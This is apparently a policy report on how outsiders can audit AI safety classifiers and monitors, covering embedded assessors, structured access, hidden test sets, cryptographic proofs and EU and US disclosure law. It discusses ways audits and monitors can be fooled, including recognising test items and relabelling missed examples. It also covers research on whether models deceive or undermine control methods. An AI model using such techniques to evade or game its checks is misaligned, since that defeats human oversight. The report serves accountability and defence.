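An example of something a monitor missed can help people evade that monitor, so a company has a stronger security reason to withhold its monitor's failures than its successes. Anthropic may therefore not have been trying to make its monitoring look better. But even if every developer withholds examples only for security reasons, the published examples will be too favourable. The same is probably true of safety classifiers, whose most sensitive test examples are the harmful ones they failed to catch.

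The review gives outsiders reason to lower their estimate of Anthropic's monitoring, but it does not show by how much. If readers would have guessed that a monitor catches 90% of incidents, it is weaker than the public evidence suggests whether it catches 85% or 20%.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After the company commented, METR made small changes, mostly to wording, and none to its conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, though a veto has an effect even when nobody uses it. If a company blocks one critical review in five, readers will see the other four, each with an accurate statement that the company did not interfere. The newer terms avoid this problem by giving Anthropic no veto.

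METR disagreed with the August report on a second subject in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). For this review it saw much more private material, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set, and that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

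In both cases METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but disagreed with some of the reasoning or evidence behind it. An auditor of a classifier could easily do the same, because a good overall figure can hide a weak safeguard, as it did in the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images.

### OpenAI's principles for assessors

OpenAI set out what it wants from outside assessors in a September 2026 document. According to Constantin's *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (2026), the document lists four areas for assessment and seven principles for the work, and defines two terms. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence, and it should name the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity.

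By this definition, Anthropic's "over 99%" would be an incomplete safety claim. It names one technique and gives a testable rate, but not the test conditions. OpenAI's own claim of "comparable" recall and precision on biological images would be even less complete, since it gives no rate to test. The definition is useful to outsiders because they can apply it to any developer's documents without private data.

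One of the four areas is the safety cases. Assessors would ask whether the evidence is good enough, whether OpenAI's teams followed the conditions they had set, and whether training rewards a model for deception or for getting around restrictions.

Another area for assessment is the safeguards around a model, including whether they withstand jailbreaks and stop the model from giving dangerous help with cyberattacks or biology. OpenAI wants assessors to have "grey box" access for this, meaning they know something about how the safeguards work but do not see everything. If that access included the scores from each layer of safeguards, assessors could distinguish a classifier's errors from those of the model it guards.

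The principles give laboratories time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and allow laboratories to request redactions. Time for repairs is sensible when a finding could help attackers, but it means a report may describe a classifier that no longer exists. The report should therefore give results from before and after the repair. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether the developer fixed the general weakness or only the cases the assessor found.

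### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI also has protocols for matters such as conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and settling disputes.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

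| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessors | Anthropic chose METR, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company | OpenAI must approve each member of the team |
| What they may see | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | A few models and selected tests, records and safety documents |
| How long they have | Access began by October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
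| Who pays | METR takes no payment | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace |
| Who controls publication | METR, with redactions in set categories | Transluce, with redactions of non-public information and nothing on internal-only models |

Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions. If OpenAI withheld the records from one kind of test, for example, readers would know not to extend the findings to that kind of test.

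The ban on publishing results about internal-only models limits an assessment of alignment more than it would limit an assessment of most safety classifiers, which guard products that people already use. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with influence over the company will see them. Transluce can also take disagreements about access or redactions to that committee.

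Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. The team will look at training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and at whether a model's reasoning about such attempts would be detectable. Apollo also has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public, a right it considers essential.

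### How far the access falls short of the promise

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the November programme fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

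Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks the company has overstated its safeguards would need courage to approach the team under these rules.

Conversations like these can be as valuable as data. An engineer might mention that the team raised a classifier's threshold after customers complained, or that a published category has never had a proper test set. An assessor with only the files might not know to look for either. Von Arx told NPR more generally that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

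OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors and wrote its September principles, said OpenAI was giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

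Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a position between the two. He welcomes the programme, thinks OpenAI picked credible organisations and notes that nobody forced it to run the programme. But he says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment, and hopes OpenAI will treat the pilot as a step towards meeting it. His view seems fair, because the terms that Transluce and Apollo have published are narrower than an employee's access, but a six-week pilot can still produce findings that no outside test could.

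The limits may affect what the assessors can conclude. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. The article attributes this concern partly to researchers at Nightingale, and the pilot has only just begun. An inconclusive result would not be a good result for OpenAI, because finding no problem in a tenth of the records is much weaker evidence than finding none in all of them.

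### Money, friendship and the power to say no

The organisations that assess AI companies depend on them for more than money. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, although AI companies have given it access to models and free usage. Losing that access would make its work much harder.

Anthropic will pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture's work will include testing model safeguards, so it could bear more directly on classifiers than METR's published assessments have.

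Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. A firm that earns a large fee from a company has a reason to avoid upsetting it, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but they work under legal standards and can lose their licences. Anthropic acknowledges that embedded evaluators do not yet have standards for what they should see or how they should report it.

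METR has attracted criticism even though it takes no fee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority over the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

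METR's reports since then partly answer this concern, because they show that METR can criticise a company it is close to. It said that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared and that the company might have missed its own early warning. A more distant assessor might still have reached harsher conclusions from the same evidence. Giving two unconnected teams the same private material and comparing their reports would test this.

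Six people can check a handful of important claims thoroughly, but they could not examine every category of every classifier at a company of Anthropic's size. A subject that METR does not mention is therefore best treated as unexamined rather than approved.

Gyges's objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's reports, but METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic could presumably end that access after an unfavorable report. A bank cannot do that to its regulator, so the comparison with bank examiners does not hold here.

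## Checking private data without publishing them: proposals and legal powers

METR and the other embedded assessors see private material because a laboratory agreed to show it to them. Researchers have proposed ways to check such material while revealing very little of it, so laboratories have fewer reasons to refuse. Lawmakers in the European Union and some US states have made certain disclosures compulsory.

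### Structured access

The term "structured access" comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which is mainly about releasing AI systems safely. Under this proposal, a developer keeps the system on its own servers and decides who may use it and for what. Users benefit from the system but don't get enough information to copy or modify it. The developer could also allow outside study, for example by letting academics test the internal workings of a model that it otherwise keeps private.

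Shevlane prefers this to publishing selected information because a developer cannot take back information it has shared, and recipients can pass it on. Both reasons apply strongly to a classifier's hardest training examples, such as disguised weapons requests.

He also describes a related idea, structured transparency, in which people learn one fact and nothing else. The standard example is a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. The equivalent for a classifier would be a check that reports how many test examples also appear in the training data, without showing any of them.

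Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what researchers would need from such an arrangement. They reviewed published research, interviewed AI researchers and sorted access into five kinds. Their work concerned language models, but each kind of access has a fairly obvious use in auditing a safety classifier.

| Kind of access | What an auditor could do with it |
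|---|---|
| Sampling: sending inputs and seeing outputs, ideally with probabilities | Measure recall and false positives at any threshold, not just the developer's |
| Fine-tuning: training the model further | See whether a few more examples of a neglected category cure the misses |
| Inspecting internal workings | Look for a reaction to the mere mention of a group |
| Modifying internal workings | Suppress that reaction and see whether the false positives disappear |
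| Further information, including training data | Count the examples behind each category and read some of them |

Bucknall and Trager found that sampling was enough for many current evaluations. But researchers often couldn't explain what they observed because they knew too little about how the developer had built the model. Auditors of Perspective had the same trouble when they found that it flagged African-American English too often.

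Their recommendations include a research interface that keeps old versions available and shows which version is in use. Developers would have to reveal little confidential information to provide this, and with such an interface Perspective's users would not have had to discover by accident that its scores had changed.

### How much an auditor needs to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for more than query access. "Black-box" access means query access, and "white-box" access adds the model's weights and internal activity. The paper also introduces "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

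Its argument about classifiers is that an auditor with black-box access can't study a product's input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. Outside-the-box access lets an auditor trace an error to the data or to a developer's decision, and choose tests the developer has not already run.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should start by asking for less. It treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, because this provides evidence about how the actual system behaves and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, since an auditor should query a deployed classifier to measure its recall but will probably need the data to learn why recall is low for one category.

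Developers raise several objections to deeper access:

- **Security.** An auditor could leak the model or the examples. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work through a restricted interface, or in a secure room on the developer's premises. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.
- **Trade secrets.** Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts, professional standards and rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think similar rules could make a leak by an auditor about as unlikely as one by an employee. Employees may even be the greater risk, because rival companies regularly recruit them.
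- **Cost.** Secure rooms and on-site visits are expensive, and Casper and colleagues concede this. They reply that other industries accept the expense.
- **Usefulness.** Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

The replies on trade secrets and cost are persuasive for most classifiers. The reply on security is weaker for a classifier that covers nuclear or biological weapons, because the auditor must read the dangerous examples to judge the labels, and a contract cannot make the auditor forget them. Few auditors will be suitable for such data.

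Developers will also dispute particular requests. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of a model's weights is probably safe to share, while some less obvious measurements could let someone reconstruct the model. They want a process in which the developer can object to a request and someone else decides. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* similarly suggests that a trusted and neutral third party, rather than the developer, could decide which applications of a model to permit.

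### A hidden test set held by a neutral body

The simplest design leaves the developer's data alone and replaces its test set with someone else's. For a classifier it would work like this:

1. A neutral body writes a definition for each category and publishes it.
2. It collects test items, has people label them, and keeps both items and labels private.
3. The developer names the version of the classifier and the threshold that it wants tested.
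4. The body runs the classifier on the items and publishes the error rates.

An outsider could then check a claim such as "this classifier catches 90% of hate speech, as the neutral body defines it". The result would not depend on the developer's choice of examples, and the developer could not train on the test items in advance.

The MLCommons consortium now runs a benchmark called AILuminate along these lines. It tests whole AI systems rather than classifiers, but it needs a classifier to judge the systems' answers. *AILuminate* (2025) describes this evaluator as a group of language models that work like a jury, some fine-tuned for the purpose. MLCommons keeps the exact models and their training data confidential. If it published them, a developer could use the same evaluator to block every answer it flagged, and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

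This is a good reason for secrecy, but it means people who rely on AILuminate have to trust a private safety classifier whose data they cannot see. At least the organisation they are trusting doesn't sell the product under test.

Hidden items also do not stay hidden for long if the neutral body has to send them to the developer's servers. The developer can try to recognise a test while it is running. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the example of a provider that removed the scam advertisements that regulators were finding in their searches, and so avoided a crackdown without paying to check its advertisements in general.

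A developer that recognises a test can pass it by changing a few answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful items and the classifier catches 850, a recall of 85%. If the developer changes 50 of the missed items to flags, the classifier meets a 90% requirement, but the version its users get does not change.

A platform can deceive an auditor more easily when the audit uses public material. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), which uses content moderation as its example, proves that a platform that knows which models an auditor will compare it with can always give answers that look both fair and honest. The neutral body therefore needs new items for every round, or a copy of the classifier that it can run on its own machines.

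### Sending the auditor's program to the data

A hidden test set provides no information about the developer's own data. To learn about those, an auditor could write a program and have the developer run it. Casper and colleagues describe one version, which they call a flexible query API:

1. The developer gives the auditor a mock data set with the same format as the real one, but with invented contents, and a mock version of the model.
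2. The auditor writes and tests an analysis on the mock versions.
3. The developer runs the finished program on the real data and model.
4. Someone checks the results for private content, and the auditor receives what passes.

With such a program, the auditor could count the training examples in each category, find duplicates, look for test examples that also appear in the training data, and recalculate recall at several thresholds. The auditor could also check claims that can't be verified from the published text, such as whether the training data included more than a handful of examples of caste hatred. When a classifier's data are under access controls, as with OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images, running such a program might be the only lawful way for most researchers to learn anything about the data.

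Checking results before release is difficult because even a count can reveal private data. If a program can count the examples that contain a particular sentence, a count of one confirms that the sentence is in the data. Data custodians often suppress very small counts for this reason. But an auditor may be looking for very small counts, such as the 31 examples of Nazi propaganda behind one of HiveTraceGuard-Pro's categories. Reporting "fewer than 50" would protect the examples and still reveal the problem.

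The developer could also use this step to hold back an embarrassing result. The auditor can guard against that by agreeing on the list of outputs before the program runs, and by publishing the name of any output the developer then withholds.

A program can calculate how often two labellers agreed, or compare the labels with another classifier's, but a person has to read some examples to judge whether the labels are right. Remote analysis therefore works best when combined with a secure room, where an auditor labels a random sample without seeing the developer's labels and takes away only the rate of disagreement.

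The auditor still has to trust the developer to run the program unchanged and on the real data. Secure hardware can help show that the program was not changed. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests in a protected area of a processor, which hides the model from the auditor and the test data from the developer. Outsiders can then verify that a specific model went through a specific test and that nobody altered the result, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains.

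*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that everyone still has to trust the hardware maker. It cites BadRAM, a practical attack on protected areas of this kind, which shows that this trust carries risk.

Hardware cannot verify that the developer loaded the right data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) notes that in an audit of Twitter, the auditor also has to be convinced that the input data are valid and that the company prepared them correctly. A developer could make this easier by depositing a digital fingerprint of its data set with a third party when it trains the classifier. Any later change to the data would change the fingerprint, so a matching fingerprint would show that the data were the same, but not that they were good.

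### Proving a score without revealing the classifier

Outsiders can use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to check a developer's published score without trusting the developer's arithmetic or any hardware. These proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls this use "verifiable testing", in which the proof shows that a reported score came from the declared test data and a fixed model.

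South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a working version for small models. Applied to a safety classifier, it would go as follows:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the classifier's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the developer cannot later find different weights that match it.
2. The developer and the auditor agree on a test set, its labels and a threshold.
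3. The developer runs the classifier on every item in the ordinary way and records the scores.
4. For each item, the developer's software produces a proof that weights with the published fingerprint give that score. This is the slow part.
5. A further proof combines the others and shows that the developer counted correctly.
6. Anyone can check the result with a small public key, without seeing the weights or, if the developer prefers, the individual scores.

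Let *W* be the private weights, *h* their published fingerprint and *t* the threshold. Each test item *x<sub>i</sub>* has a label *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if not. The proof shows that the developer knows some *W* for which both of these are true:

$$\text{fingerprint}(W) = h \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \frac{\sum_i y_i \cdot [\,f_W(x_i) > t\,]}{\sum_i y_i}$$

The bracket is 1 if the classifier's score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise, so *R* is the recall. The statement has to include the threshold, because otherwise the developer could prove a high recall at a low threshold and then use a higher threshold in its product.

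A user who doubts that the tested classifier is the one in use can ask for proof that it produced a particular live answer. South and colleagues suggest challenging answers at random, since proving every answer would be expensive. If a developer secretly used a cheaper classifier for 5% of requests, 59 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching it, as long as the developer couldn't predict which requests would be challenged.

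#### What a proof costs now

Until recently, such proofs took too much computation to use on large models. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single step of output from a language model with only 250,000 parameters. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on ways to verify AI output with less computation, collected figures for larger models and described such proofs as impractical.

The computation these proofs require has since dropped a great deal. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, in November. According to *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026), it lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. The timings below come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

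| System | Size of model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per step |
| zkLLM, 2024, as reported in *DiFR* | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass through the model |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve, 2026, as reported by Solberg | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches |

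According to Solberg, a proof for a request of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the answer. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the overhead for FlashProve is 70 to 95 times.

At Sable's price, proving a classifier's answers on 3,000 long test items would cost about $190 and take one processor a little over three days. The actual cost would probably be lower, because most safety classifiers have fewer than 32 billion parameters and most requests are shorter than 4,096 tokens. Cost is no longer a good reason to reject proofs for a one-off test, but proving the answer to every request would still be a heavy burden.

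Sable has two drawbacks for this purpose. First, its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a private model's weights, so he recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve does hide the weights. Second, Sable proves the output of a converted model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. The converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Unless a developer deployed the converted classifier, the proven score would belong to a slightly different classifier from the one in use.

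#### What a proof leaves open

The proof shows only that the score was calculated correctly from the labels, which may themselves be wrong. If a classifier catches 700 of 1,000 harmful items, its recall is 70%. If the developer then relabels 223 of the missed items as harmless, recall rises to 700 out of 777, or 90.1%, and the developer can prove that figure rigorously. It could get a similar result by leaving disguised requests out of the test set. South and colleagues acknowledge that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and add that a score on a private test set carries no information by itself.

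A developer that knows the test items can also cheat when the labels are correct. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built a model that passed a cryptographic audit with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but had less than 30% accuracy on new data of the same kind. They manipulated the training data without breaking the cryptography. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable to such attacks.

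The proposed remedy is to keep the test data independent of the model and its training data. In practice, the developer should publish the fingerprint first, and a neutral body should then choose and label the test items. The developer will see those items when it produces the proof, so the body can't use them again.

A proof of "verifiable training" can also show that a developer produced a model by running a stated procedure on a committed data set. A developer could use one to show that the data an auditor had inspected were the data used to train the classifier. In 2024, *Trustless Audits* put the cost at $2,417 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny pictures. A modern text classifier would be a much larger job.

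### The European duty to report error rates

None of these designs will help if the developer declines to take part. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it. The broadest legal duty so far comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. All but the smallest must publish a report at least once a year on how they moderate content. If they use automated tools, Article 15 requires them to include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

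Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. No AI lab's model card includes this much information about a text classifier.

The duty applies only partly to AI laboratories. A social network that uses OpenAI's free classifier has to report on its own automated moderation, but supplying the classifier does not by itself require OpenAI to report on it. A chatbot falls under the act only if it counts as an intermediary service, most likely through a search feature. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold for the largest services.

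Companies have been publishing these reports since 2023, but the error rates are of limited use because Article 15 does not define an error or require companies to report recall or the data behind the rates. Meta, for instance, has reported how often it restores content that its automated systems had removed, a rate that depends on how many people appeal. A platform's software might remove a million posts, 200,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal a tenth of the wrongful removals and half of those appeals succeed, the platform restores 10,000 posts and can report an error rate of 1%, when the true rate is 20%. The calculation also leaves out harmful posts that the software missed.

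The DSA also requires the largest platforms to submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database, and research on those records gives further grounds for caution. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent, with the most inconsistencies at X. The study covered records of decisions, not error rates, but there is little reason to expect the same companies to take more care over error rates, which outsiders cannot recalculate.

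A record in the database shows whether a platform used automation to find a post or to decide on it, but not whether the decision was right. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect the data for their reports using common templates, which should at least make the figures easier to compare.

### Data access for vetted researchers

Under Article 40 of the DSA, a researcher can apply to a national regulator for data that a very large platform or search engine keeps private. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and be able to keep the data secure. The project must concern risks to society in the EU or the measures that platforms take against them. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data.

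The Commission's detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, and they give data about algorithmic content moderation systems as an example of what researchers may request. In principle, researchers can therefore use Article 40 to obtain a classifier's test results and perhaps its labelled examples. A company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must then propose another way to provide what the researcher needs. Remote analysis or a secure room would be obvious options.

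In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to publicly accessible data, which a simpler part of the same article requires. A platform that resists sharing public posts will presumably resist sharing its moderation data even more. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* also warns that compulsory data access has practical limits and leaves room for interference, since the provider still controls what it hands over.

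Regulators have stronger powers than researchers. They can require a very large platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them, and the Commission can demand access to databases and algorithms. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents on its recommendation system and for technical access to investigate content moderation directly. The public sees only the findings that officials later publish.

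### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act fits the companies that make chatbots better. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Providers whose models pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate their models, test them against attack and reduce the risks they find. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

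Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. If that is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

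The act does not mention safety classifiers in these articles, and a classifier that only scores text for harm is probably not a general-purpose model. But a provider may rely on a classifier to control a systemic risk, as Anthropic does for biology. The Commission could then reasonably ask how many harmful requests the classifier misses and what test data support the answer. It is less clear whether the Commission could insist on seeing the training examples, and a company would have good reason to contest that demand.

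At the start of December 2026, these powers had been in force for only four months. Under the act, the Commission need not announce each request and officials must protect trade secrets, so the public might not hear about a request for a classifier's data even if a company complied. The accompanying code of practice, which several leading laboratories have signed, also provides for outside evaluators with "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

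### State laws in the United States

No state law in the US clearly gives outsiders access to a classifier's data. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation of its rules on publishing safety documents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar publication duties and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Either law could expose a false public statement about a safeguard if someone who knew the truth came forward.

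California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, but it seems to leave out safety classifiers, whose data an auditor of safeguards would want to know about. A classifier that outputs only a score does not generate anything, and the law exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity.

Another California law, SB 243, comes closest to requiring figures on detection. It covers companion chatbots, whose operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators will have to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Error rates can't be calculated from this count alone. An operator that reports 10,000 referrals might have reached nearly every user at risk or one in ten, and the law does not require it to report how many referrals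 were false alarms.

A US version of the DSA's reporting duty would also face a constitutional obstacle. California's AB 587 required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. X sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they compelled companies to speak on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them. A law that required companies to report only measured error rates might survive, since a rate is closer to fact than opinion, but the rate would still depend on somebody's definition of hate speech.

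Investigators have more latitude than legislators to demand private data. State attorneys general who suspect that a company has deceived consumers can subpoena documents, which could include a classifier's internal test results. The Federal Trade Commission can also order companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions.
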